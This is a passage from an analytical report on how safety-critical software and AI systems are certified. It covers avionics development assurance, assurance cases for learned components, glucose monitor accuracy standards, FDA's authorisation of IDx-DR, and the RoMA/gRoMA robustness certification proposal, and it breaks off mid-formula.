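The most impressive evidence for development assurance is the safety record of airliners. Daniels and Tudor report that investigators have not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under DO-178B or DO-178C and failed to implement its requirements correctly. DO-178B dates from 1992, and by 2021 there were 27,012 commercial jets in service.

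The record is good, but the claim is narrower than "no crash has involved certified software", and Daniels and Tudor acknowledge that software contributed to a small number of accidents. The argument also rests on service history, the kind of evidence they distrust for individual programs. It pools many different programs and can't separate the effect of the standard from that of pilots, backup systems and cautious design. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told a meeting that it would not accept development assurance, which is what the standard provides, as the only protection against a shared error that disables all of an aircraft's flight controls, although the document it cited was a draft that it never formally issued.

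The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) found the link between good process and good software too weak for a good process to count as evidence of dependability. It warned that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

Most of the accidents that did involve software trace back to its requirements. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late. The software was required to deploy them only when both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. The three-test example above follows the same rule, and a program that kept the spoilers shut with only one wheel loaded would pass all three tests. In São Paulo in 2007, another A320 overran the runway after the pilot pulled back only one thrust lever, because the other engine's reverser was out of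 order. The software would not deploy either reverser unless both levers were at idle or in reverse.

The most serious case is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A function called MCAS was supposed to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. In both accidents the sensor reading was false. Daniels and Tudor conclude that MCAS implemented its requirements correctly, but that those requirements led it to apply full nose-down trim after a sensor failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because the company assumed pilots would promptly counteract it. Every later step of certification relies on that rating being correct.

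Random sampling of flights would probably not have caught the problem either, because few flights include a failed sensor. The accidents do show that DO-178C gives assurance only relative to the requirements. Daniels and Tudor call requirements the weak link in avionics software and want the industry to concentrate on improving them.

### Learned models have no requirements to trace

This approach is even harder to apply to a trained model because its developers cannot write down in detail what it should do. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the set of training examples as the specification of a learned component. That specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Developers rely on the model to treat a new input much like the examples that resemble it, but the model may use a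 resemblance that is irrelevant to the task. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. No requirement mentioned snow, and a reviewer could not have found the mistake by reading the model's weights.

Coverage measurements also lose most of their meaning. A typical neural network runs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one test image can execute almost every line of code and provide little evidence about the next image. The argument from perfection also fails. The National Academies expect learned components to have significant error rates, which makes P practically zero. The fleet's safety then depends on the failure rate, which DO-178C does not assign.

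The National Academies propose applying the discipline of development assurance to data. Developers would divide the conditions of use into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and set an accuracy target for each. A separate team would specify and collect its own test data. Each component would also have a novelty detector to flag inputs unlike those in training. Engineers can measure the detector's error rate on unfamiliar objects held back from training, but the result is valid only if those objects are typical of the unfamiliar ones the system will meet in use, and nobody can check that beforehand. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards and that developers must redesign them to maintain verified accuracy in all their operating conditions.

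### Failure rates for learned components in aircraft

Aviation engineers are now considering failure rates for learned software. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025), a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a numerical safety objective for learned components. Pai shows how to turn such an objective into a requirement for a neural network that spots "No Entry" signs from a taxiing aircraft and alerts the crew.

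The safety assessment rates a failure of the alert as minor, with a limit of one in 1,000 flight hours. After dividing this risk among the components and allowing for two signs on an average flight, Pai arrives at a limit for the sign detector of two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six of them, so it fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If it misses the sign in each image independently with probability q, the chance of failure is the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of

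C(12, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(12 − i),

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The sum reaches two in 10,000 when q is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives a failure probability of about one in 20,000. A network that is wrong on one image in ten can thus meet a limit 500 times stricter, because the system needs only half of the images to be right. By a cautious formula that makes no assumption about the distribution of the data, confirming the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points takes 26,393 independent images.

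The method's weak point is its assumption that misses in successive images are independent. If mud hides a sign in one image, it probably hides it in all 12. Suppose the network misses 1% of signs in all 12 images and has a miss rate of about 9% per image on the rest. It still meets the 10% requirement, but the system fails on at least 1% of signs, 50 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but defends the assumption as a way of setting requirements, provided that testers then verify those requirements, including the original limit, on realistic image sequences. Verifying that limit directly with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 approaches to signs without a failure. The method also leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the current requirements too optimistic. The example is also an easy one, because pilots are supposed to see the signs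 for themselves, and the limit for a catastrophic failure would be a million times stricter.

Pai's work has contributed to a standard for machine learning in aircraft that committees of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, are writing together. They had not published it when Pai's paper appeared in 2025. EASA has got further with its rules. It published its first proposal in November 2025, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The proposal sets general standards of assurance, human factors and ethics for AI that assists or cooperates with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will adapt these standards to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also extended its concept paper on AI to cover advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent,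 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

### Assurance cases

A fixed list of objectives suits a technology that engineers understand well. For newer technology, a developer can write an assurance case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Research Council recommended assurance cases for critical software in general. Under its proposal, developers could choose their methods but would have to state exactly which properties they claim, under what assumptions and preferably with what numerical level of dependability. They would then have to support each claim with tests and analysis. As a rule of thumb, reviewing the case should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to write.

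*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for safety arguments. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies them to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses radar and a camera to avoid hitting pedestrians on simulated country roads.

1. The top claim is that the pedestrian detector satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in its defined environment. These come from the requirement for the whole system, which must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
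2. To support this, the developers must show that the trained model satisfies the requirements, and that it continues to do so once they have installed it in the full system.
3. The claim about the model divides again. The developers must show that they have translated the safety requirements correctly into requirements for a model, and that the model meets them. In SMIRK, "if" becomes a duty to identify any pedestrian whom the car would hit within four seconds, and "only if" a duty to reject inputs unlike the training data. Inspections by reviewers from the partner organisations support the translation.
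4. The duty to identify pedestrians becomes a set of measurable targets. The detector must be 93% accurate within 80 metres, for example, and miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
5. The evidence for each target is a test on images that had no influence on training. Separate arguments defend the choice of data and the training process, and tests of the complete brake in the simulator support the claim about installation.

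The case lets a reviewer see where to object. The 7% miss rate applies to single images, and the camera takes ten a second, so the rate is less alarming for a brake than it sounds. Another target requires that in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector must miss a pedestrian no more than once. If misses were independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate at every distance would fail this target, because about 4% of sequences would contain two or more misses. The sequence target is therefore stricter unless misses cluster, and clustered misses are more dangerous than isolated ones.

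The source of the 93% is harder to defend. Borg and colleagues took it from an illustrative example in AMLAS and checked it empirically, whereas Pai derives the target for sign detection from a tolerable failure rate. AMLAS does not set an acceptable level of risk. It takes the system's safety requirements, including any risk targets, as an input and records the assumption that they were identified correctly. A developer could complete every step of the template and still have a detector that misses too many pedestrians, much as MCAS met requirements that were unsafe.

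Even this small example required 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence. Borg and colleagues found that simulated training images limit what the detector can learn about objects that are not pedestrians. This matters because a driver can do almost nothing to counteract sudden braking for a false alarm. They claim to have shown enough evidence for the detector within its simulated world, but warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

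## Tolerance standards for medical devices

SMIRK's developers borrowed their 93% target from an example. Makers of some medical devices can take such figures from a tolerance standard.

Doctors and patients have long worked with instruments that err, and the best argument for tolerances is that most of these errors don't affect treatment. A person with diabetes, for example, may use a home meter to decide how much insulin to inject. If their blood glucose is 150 milligrams per decilitre and the meter shows 160, they will inject about the same dose as they would after a perfect reading. If it is 60, which is dangerously low, and the meter shows 250, they may inject insulin, which lowers glucose further, when they urgently need sugar. A tolerance standard can allow small errors on nearly every reading and large ones on very few. Rejecting every meter that errs would leave patients with no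 readings, and setting a single tolerated error rate would first require the regulator to decide whether 160 counts as an error.

### Home glucose meters

Home blood glucose meters analyse a drop of blood on a disposable test strip. The international standard for their accuracy, ISO 15197, dates from 2003 and became stricter in 2013. *System accuracy evaluation of 18 CE-marked current-generation blood glucose monitoring systems* (Pleus, Baumstark and colleagues, 2020) sets out the current requirements. At least 95% of readings must be within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value when that value is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% of it otherwise. At least 99% must also fall in the two safest zones of an error grid, a chart that sorts errors by their effect on treatment.

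*The Financial Impact of Inaccurate Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems* reports that the 2003 version had the same 95% requirement but allowed errors of up to 20% at 75 mg/dL and above. ISO (2013) said the new version accounts for 99% of results instead of 95%, presumably because of the error grid.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers ISO 15197 insufficient. In its 2020 guidance, the FDA asks for 95% of readings to be within 15% and 99% to be within 20% at every glucose level. The table shows the largest error that each document allows for 95% of readings.

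| Laboratory value (mg/dL) | ISO 2003 | ISO 2013 | FDA 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| 90 | 18 | 15 | 13.5 |
| 200 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 300 | 60 | 45 | 45 |

The 2013 revision changed nothing for readings below 75 mg/dL, where errors are most urgent. One of FDA's complaints is that the standard does not adequately cover this range, and the sampling rules support this criticism. A manufacturer takes blood samples from at least 100 people and measures each sample twice, but only 5% of the samples have to be at or below 50 mg/dL. With 100 samples, that is five samples and ten readings. A meter could still meet the 95% requirement with all ten readings outside the tolerance band, provided the other 190 were within it and the ten errors were mild enough for the error grid.

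ISO 15197 applies its 95% requirement to the observed share of readings within its error limits, with no confidence bound. If the 200 readings were independent, a batch of strips with a true share of exactly 95% would pass 58% of the time. Three batches have to pass, which lowers the chance to 20%. A product with a true share of 97% would pass all three 88% of the time, and one with 93% would pass less than 1% of the time. Requiring three passes therefore gives some of the protection of a confidence bound, but the result for a product near 95% still depends on luck. Pleus and colleagues tested one batch for each of 18 meters on sale in Europe. Fourteen met the 95% requirement, two of them with exactly 190 readings within the limits, and one of the four that failed had 189.

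FDA wants at least 350 ordinary users to test themselves with a blood glucose meter, using only the draft instructions. Manufacturers must also test at least 50 prepared blood samples below 80 mg/dL and 50 above 250 mg/dL. If a meter is inaccurate at very low levels, the manufacturer should raise the bottom of its measuring range, normally to no more than 50 mg/dL. Below that, the meter should show a message such as "LOW" instead of a number, so that users still learn the most important thing, which is that their glucose is low.

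The requirement that 99% of readings be within 20% allows three of 350 readings to be further off. FDA asks the manufacturer to explain each one and to show why such errors would not endanger users "when billions of tests are performed". At a rate of three in 350, a billion tests would produce more than eight million such errors. The guidance is not binding, and FDA may clear a less accurate meter if its other features compensate. FDA also says it expects meters to meet the criteria with available technology, so the limits reflect what manufacturers can achieve as well as what patients need.

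### Weighing an error by the treatment it would cause

An error of 40 mg/dL in a blood glucose reading can be trivial or dangerous. A patient at 300 whose meter shows 340 needs insulin either way, while a patient at 60 whose meter shows 100 will think nothing is wrong. Error grids account for this difference by plotting each reading against the laboratory value and dividing the chart into zones according to what the patient or doctor would do next.

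Clarke and colleagues proposed the first widely used grid in 1987. *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo* explains its five zones, and the table gives an example of each.

| Zone | True value | Reading | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 165 | Within 20%, so clinically accurate |
| B | 150 | 190 | More than 20% off, but no wrong treatment |
| C | 120 | 250 | Unnecessary treatment |
| D | 50 | 110 | Failure to notice a dangerous level |
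| E | 50 | 250 | Treatment for the opposite problem |

ISO 15197 uses a later version, the consensus grid, which Parkes and colleagues drew up in 2000 from a survey of 100 endocrinologists. Its zones rank errors by their effect on the patient's health, from little or none in zone B to dangerous in zone E. *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* reports that nobody has developed a grid for newborns, so the existing ones may not reflect how accurate a meter needs to be for them.

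The zones are based on clinicians' opinions about harm, which change as treatment changes. *The surveillance error grid* (2014) describes the older grids as based on out-of-date medical practice. For the new grid, 206 clinicians rated the danger of various errors in four patient scenarios, and the average ratings were used to give each pair of true and measured glucose values its own risk score. Ratings differed little between types of patient or clinician, which suggests that the scores reflect more than individual opinion. The latest version, *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix* (2024), is the work of 89 experts. It returns to five zones and applies them to both home meters and continuous monitors. There is less direct evidence of harm. *The Financial Impact of Inaccurate Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems* notes that no human trial had yet demonstrated the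 clinical effect of inaccurate meters, and relies on a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes.

A more serious objection is that the ISO rule requires 99% of readings to be in zones A and B but sets no limit on how bad the remaining 1% may be. Someone who tests four times a day with a meter at this limit would get about 15 readings a year outside those zones. *Why specifications for allowable glucose meter errors should include 100%* argues that a reading of 300 for a true value of 30 is a failure event, which either happens or does not, and that standards should set a goal of zero results in zone E. The goal makes sense, but no practical test can show that a meter has reached it. Even if none of the 600 readings from three batches is in zone E, the 95% upper bound on the rate of zone E readings is about 0.5%.

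### Continuous monitors that control insulin pumps

A continuous glucose monitor takes frequent readings from a sensor worn by the patient. Some monitors send these readings straight to an automated insulin pump, which can act on a wrong reading before anyone notices. FDA created a category for these "integrated" monitors in March 2018, when it authorised the Dexcom G6. The category's requirements, which FDA calls special controls, are in section 862.1355 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) gives the full text.

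| Monitor's reading | Limit on ordinary errors | Limit on large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| All readings | Over 87% within 20% | None |

In every case, the lower 95% confidence bound on the observed share, not just the share itself, must exceed the required figure. Under the rule, the monitor must also never show less than 70 mg/dL when the true value is above 180, or more than 180 when the true value is below 70. Because a pump may respond to the direction of change, no more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by over 1 mg/dL a minute when it is falling by over 2, or falling by over 1 when it is rising by over 2.

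The separate ranges keep accurate normal readings from masking inaccurate low ones. If 5% of readings are low, a monitor that is accurate on 30% of those and 90% of the rest is accurate on 87% overall. The requirement for ordinary errors is loosest in the middle range, where a patient is in the least immediate danger.

In the low range, the manufacturer therefore has to beat 85% by enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. For n independent readings, the necessary margin is roughly

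1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15/n),

where 1.645 is the number of standard errors that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. The exact requirement is somewhat higher in small samples.

| Low readings in the study | Accurate readings needed | Margin over 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 7 points |
| 500 | 87.8% | 2.8 points |
| 2,000 | 86.4% | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 85.6% | 0.6 points |

Four times as many readings halve the margin, so a larger study helps the manufacturer.

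The readings are not independent, because a badly placed sensor may read too low all day. Suppose the 2,000 low readings come from 50 sensors, 40 from each, and errors on the same sensor have a correlation of 0.1. The readings then carry as much information as about 400 independent ones, and the monitor needs about 88% instead of 86.4% to pass. The rule does not specify how manufacturers should allow for this correlation.

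The ban on opposite readings has the reverse effect, making larger studies riskier for the manufacturer even though they are more informative. A monitor that gives such a reading once in 10,000 times has a 90% chance of passing a study with 1,000 relevant readings but only a 37% chance with 10,000. No study can show that a monitor will never make these errors, so the ban is best understood as a way of catching monitors that make them fairly often.

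### An AI system that diagnoses without a doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis in any field of medicine without a clinician interpreting the images. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph each eye twice, and the software reports that it detected more than mild disease, that it did not, or that the images are too poor to judge.

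Such a system produces a category rather than a number, so the regulator can't set a band around the true value. Instead, it sets minimum rates for sensitivity, the medical term for recall, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the system clears. For IDx-DR, "healthy" includes people with mild disease.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the decision. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder of the company. To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept the results from IDx until the data were final.

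The trial enrolled 900 people at ten doctors' offices who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Partway through, recruiters began seeking people with poor glucose control to find enough cases. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then used another camera to take wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and also took scans that measure retinal thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs, and their majority vote served as the reference.

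The system detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 others. After a statistical adjustment, which corrected specificity for the selective recruitment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

FDA's decision summary, reproduced in *IDx-DR* by the consultancy Innolitics, gives thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded both. However, they tested statistically whether sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, and used the higher figures as the assumed performance when calculating how many patients they needed. The trial therefore showed with confidence that sensitivity was above 75%, but only the estimate, not its lower bound, was above 85%. Under the 95% bound that FDA applies to glucose monitors,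 the system would have had to detect 177 of the 198 patients to show a sensitivity above 85%. Specificity passed under both standards.

According to both FDA's summary and Abràmoff and colleagues, the thresholds also reflected the expected number of participants and regulatory requirements, not purely a judgement about harm.

Other evidence supports the decision better. The system caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so nearly all of its misses were milder cases, which a later test might still catch in time. Earlier studies of different patients had found sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% for ophthalmologists examining the eye directly. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, so many of them would otherwise not be tested at all.

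The system gave no result for 33 of the 852 patients whom the expert readers had graded. Ten of those 33 had more than mild disease, and the sensitivity figure excludes them. This is reasonable as long as clinics follow the label, which says patients without a result must have another test or see an eye specialist. Another 40 patients had no expert grading. If the system had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above 75%.

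The measured accuracy also depended on the reference standard. Thickness scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, but the expert readers had found it in the photographs of only six of them. Counting these cases as disease lowered the system's sensitivity from 87.2% to 85.9%. This reference standard relied on expert judgement, whereas a laboratory can determine the true value for a blood sample to within a percent or two.

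### Where later thresholds come from

FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR created a new category of device, with its own special controls. These set no minimum figures for accuracy, unlike the controls for glucose monitors, so FDA decides case by case whether a device is accurate enough. A manufacturer must report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, test the system under the expected conditions of use, and not treat several images from one patient as independent without good reason.

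Most later products reach the market through clearance, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Two retinopathy systems that FDA cleared in 2022 had to meet different criteria. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists a required sensitivity above 82% and specificity above 87% for a competitor of IDx-DR. The competitor achieved 93% and 91% in a study of 531 people. For an updated version of IDx-DR, Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives equivalence to the previous version as the criterion. The manufacturer tested the update on data from the 2017 trial and obtained 87.7% sensitivity and 90.1% specificity. Reusing the data avoided a new trial, but it meant that a second version was tested on the same patients.

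*Definitive Guide to AI/ML SaMD Acceptance Criteria* (Shrestha, 2025) reports that FDA's guidance offered no specific numbers. Manufacturers propose their own thresholds, and FDA may ask for higher ones. Shrestha, a partner at Innolitics, used a language model to extract figures from the public summaries of 784 AI devices. The median required sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, and the median results were about 90% and 93%. Shrestha checked only a sample of the extracted figures and warns of errors. The figures also combine many years and kinds of device, so they can't show whether FDA was stricter in 2025 than before, and they end before 2026.

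In the guide, Shrestha ranks the ways a manufacturer can justify a threshold. The best is a special control that specifies a number, followed by the threshold of an earlier device, published clinical results, and expert opinion. If a manufacturer knows only the sensitivity or specificity that the earlier device achieved, Shrestha suggests subtracting ten percentage points and rounding to the nearest multiple of five.

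For a competitor of IDx-DR, this method would give thresholds of 75% and 80%. If that competitor only just met them, a third product compared with it could aim for 65% and 70%. Such a decline is not inevitable, since AEYE-DS had to do considerably better than the rule of thumb suggests. But a threshold based on a previous product is evidence of what FDA has accepted, and it reflects patient risk only if someone weighed that risk for the first product in the chain.

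### When the output is free text

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is a much harder case. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Reuter (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, reports that the agency is considering the "unique risks" of the technology as well as its promise. The paper is not a rule, and the advice FDA received conflicts. FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

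The paper proposes rating devices by how independently they act and how consequential a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach on behalf of members that include device manufacturers and AI developers. The same reasoning already applies to glucose monitors, where error grids classify errors by their consequences and FDA wrote special controls for monitors that can drive a pump. A regulator can use such a rating to decide how strict to be, but the rating doesn't settle how to count errors.

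When a program summarizes a patient's hospital record for the family doctor, there is no reference text to compare the summary with, because two good doctors would write different ones. A reviewer can check each statement against the record, but the error rate depends on whether it is measured per statement or per summary. If the program makes 40 mistakes in 100 summaries of 20 statements each, it is wrong in 2% of statements, but 40% of the summaries contain a mistake if each mistake is in a different one. Omissions are harder to count because someone has to decide what the summary should have included.

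Severity is no easier to standardise. A glucose error consists of two numbers, so clinicians could rate every possible error once, and anyone can now look up the risk of a new one. Nobody can list in advance every false sentence that a language model might write about a patient. Leaving out a penicillin allergy could kill one patient and make no difference to another who will never need the drug. Clinicians would have to judge each mistake in context, and they would sometimes disagree. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one summary in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, they would need to check about 3,000 summaries and find no dangerous mistakes. At 15 minutes each, that would take 750 hours for a single version of the program.

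Consistency is also harder to measure for language models than for devices whose outputs are fixed categories. IDx tested whether its results depended on the operator or the camera, using 240 sets of images from 24 people, and found 99.6% agreement. A computer can calculate that figure by checking whether the categories match. A language model may describe the same record differently each time, and someone has to decide whether the difference matters.

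Device manufacturers often build on another company's language model and may know little about how its developer trained it. The discussion paper suggests that these developers could voluntarily give FDA confidential "master files". In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to an arrangement for drugs, in which the maker of a gel capsule tells FDA the ingredients without revealing them to the drug company. Master files would give FDA some evidence about how developers built the model but would not supply a reference value for its outputs.

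Manufacturers can still use part of the tolerance method if they restrict what the software may say. The summary program could be limited to answering "yes", "no" or "not stated" for a fixed list of important items, such as whether the record mentions a penicillin allergy. Reviewers could then measure sensitivity and specificity for each item, set stricter limits where errors are dangerous, and apply confidence bounds as FDA does for glucose monitors. The diagnostic model that Qiu and colleagues tested is close to this, since it gives one diagnosis per patient, which a reviewer can compare with a reference. Someone would still need to read any free text that the program writes around the list.

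## Proposals for certifying AI systems

The FDA could write accuracy limits for glucose monitors because every monitor does the same job and gives the same kind of output. A general law on AI has to cover programs that sort job applications, score borrowers and brake cars, and legislators have so far avoided putting an error rate in such a law. Two papers from 2026 disagree about who should set the rate. One proposes that a public authority set an acceptable rate for each use before anyone tests the system. The other would let the company that sells the system choose the rate and require it to justify its choice.

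### A failure limit fixed by an authority

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying AI systems in two stages. First, a competent authority sets the highest failure probability it will tolerate and the input domain, meaning the variations in wording, lighting or sensor noise that the system must withstand. The developer then uses a statistical tool to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure probability within that domain. The system receives a certificate if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

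The scheme's strength is that it separates a question of values from a question of fact. Levy and Perl compare the authority's decision to setting a speed limit, which is done without proof that every driver below the limit is safe. Society accepts the remaining accidents because people want to travel. AI developers already make similar decisions silently when they choose what to train for and when to release. Publishing a limit would let the people affected contest it before the system is used.

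An outside body could also check a certificate by repeating the test behind it, as with other statistical acceptance tests. Oversight logs and lists of responsible officers cannot be checked this way because they contain no testable predictions.

Levy and Perl emphasise variations in the input because benchmark results can depend on trivial details. Earlier work that Perl co-wrote found that leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20% after minor changes to the prompt's format.

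### How RoMA and gRoMA work

The proposed tool is RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), together with its extension, gRoMA, both of which Levy helped develop. Levy and Katz (2021) designed RoMA for neural networks that classify images.

1. The tester takes one image and makes many copies, each with small random changes to its pixels. No change may exceed a fixed size.
2. The network classifies every copy. For each one, the tester records the highest confidence score that the network gives to any wrong category.
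3. A statistical test checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, the tester rescales them with a formula called the Box-Cox transformation and checks again. If they fail a second time, RoMA gives no result.
4. The tester fits a bell curve to the scores. The area of the curve beyond a chosen confidence threshold, such as 60%, is the estimated probability of a confident mistake.
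5. gRoMA repeats these steps for a random sample of correctly classified images from one category and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error of an average, to calculate how far the result could be from the truth.

Using a bell curve reduces the number of altered copies a tester needs. If only one altered copy in a million causes a mistake, a tester who counts mistakes will need millions of copies to see any. With the curve, a thousand copies can yield an estimate even if none of them causes a mistake.

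In Levy and Katz's worked example, the wrong-category scores for 10,000 copies of one image averaged 49.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. The 60% threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. By their calculation, 95.9% of the curve lies below the threshold, and this percentage is the network's robustness score for that image.

That score is more flattering than it looks. A network's confidence scores add up to 100%, so a wrong category with more than 50% must have beaten the right one. On the fitted curve, that happens for about 49% of the copies. RoMA ignores most of these mistakes because the network made them with less than 60% confidence, and Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is low. This is reasonable for a system with an operator who has time to respond, but an automatic brake has neither. (Levy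 and Perl use the Greek letter δ for both the confidence threshold and the tolerated failure probability, which are unrelated.)

### How accurate the estimates are

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides up the whole input domain and calculates the true failure rate. Exact Count is so slow that it finished within 24 hours for only six small artificial networks.

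| True failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% |
| 20.88% | 20.76% |
| 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 55.44% | 54.44% |
| 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 95.35% | 95.41% |

Every estimate is within one percentage point of the true failure rate, which is impressive for a method that took about eight minutes per network. But even the best of these networks fails on more than a tenth of its inputs, which is too many to certify it for any important use. The two largest errors underestimate the failure rate. For five networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, RoMA estimated failure rates between 0.8% and 2.8%, but these estimates can't be checked because Exact Count ran out of time.

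Levy and Perl conclude from this comparison that RoMA can provide the accuracy that mission-critical fields demand. The comparison can't support that conclusion for the limit they have in mind, one failure in a billion, because an error of one percentage point is ten million times that limit.

Relying on a bell curve causes the most trouble at such low rates. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is usually only a little over three above it. The sample would therefore have no data in the part of the curve that decides whether the system passes. Suppose one altered copy in 100,000 shows a particular pattern of glare, and the network fails on all those copies. A sample of 1,000 would miss the pattern 99% of the time, and the network could pass with a failure rate 10,000 times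 the limit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing a narrow but catastrophic weakness would lead to false certification.

The scores often do not follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Levy and Katz found that, before rescaling, the scores were normally distributed for fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images. With rescaling, RoMA gave a result for 82% of queries in one experiment and 90% in another. In tests on language models that classify sentences as positive or negative, the scores were normally distributed for 75–82% of sentences when the tester replaced words with similar ones, but not when the tester introduced typing errors. The estimate for typing errors was still close, at 94.4% against a true value of 94.6%, but the method offers no guarantee when the scores are not normally distributed.

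If the scores fail the test, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the input domain until they pass, and stating which inputs the certificate excludes. This is honest, but it means that the certificate's scope depends on where the scores pass a mathematical test. For example, a certificate for synonyms is of little use to a regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot can cope with typing errors.

### Stability and accuracy

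A more basic problem is that gRoMA tests only images that the network already classifies correctly. If the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake discussed earlier, recognised 930 of 1,000 pedestrians, gRoMA would discard the 70 that the detector missed and alter the images of the other 930. The detector would get a perfect score if it recognised every altered copy, even though it had missed 7% of the pedestrians.

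*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) gave robustness scores between 99.5% and 99.9%, depending on the category, to a network that classified 93.7% of its test images correctly. Airplanes had the highest score, but all the images sampled for that category showed one airliner model, the Airbus A320-200, which also appeared in the training data.

The same test used 100 images per category and allowed an error of five percentage points. The researchers reported that the chance of a larger error was below 0.16% for every category, but this figure assumes that no image's score would be more than five standard deviations from the average. Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that scores cannot exceed, and the only certain limits here are 0% and 100%. With those limits, the chance that the average overstates robustness by more than five points could be as high as 61%, and lowering this bound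 to 1% would take 922 images per category.

Scores by category are still useful. Levy and Katz found that small random changes caused confident mistakes about cats nearly five times as often as about trucks. They suggest that a buyer of a traffic-sign reader could require a higher score for stop signs than for parking signs.

gRoMA therefore answers a narrower question than a buyer usually has. Its score shows how often a small disturbance turns a right answer into a confident wrong one. A certificate of acceptable error would also need the error rate on undisturbed cases, which an ordinary random sample measures directly.

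### The braking example and one in a billion

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic emergency brake that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. The authority sets a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours, which is aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. It divides this budget among three disturbances: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. If ω is how often the car meets a disturbance and P is the failure probability when it does, the total must satisfy

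ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + ω₃P₃ ≤ 10⁻⁹.

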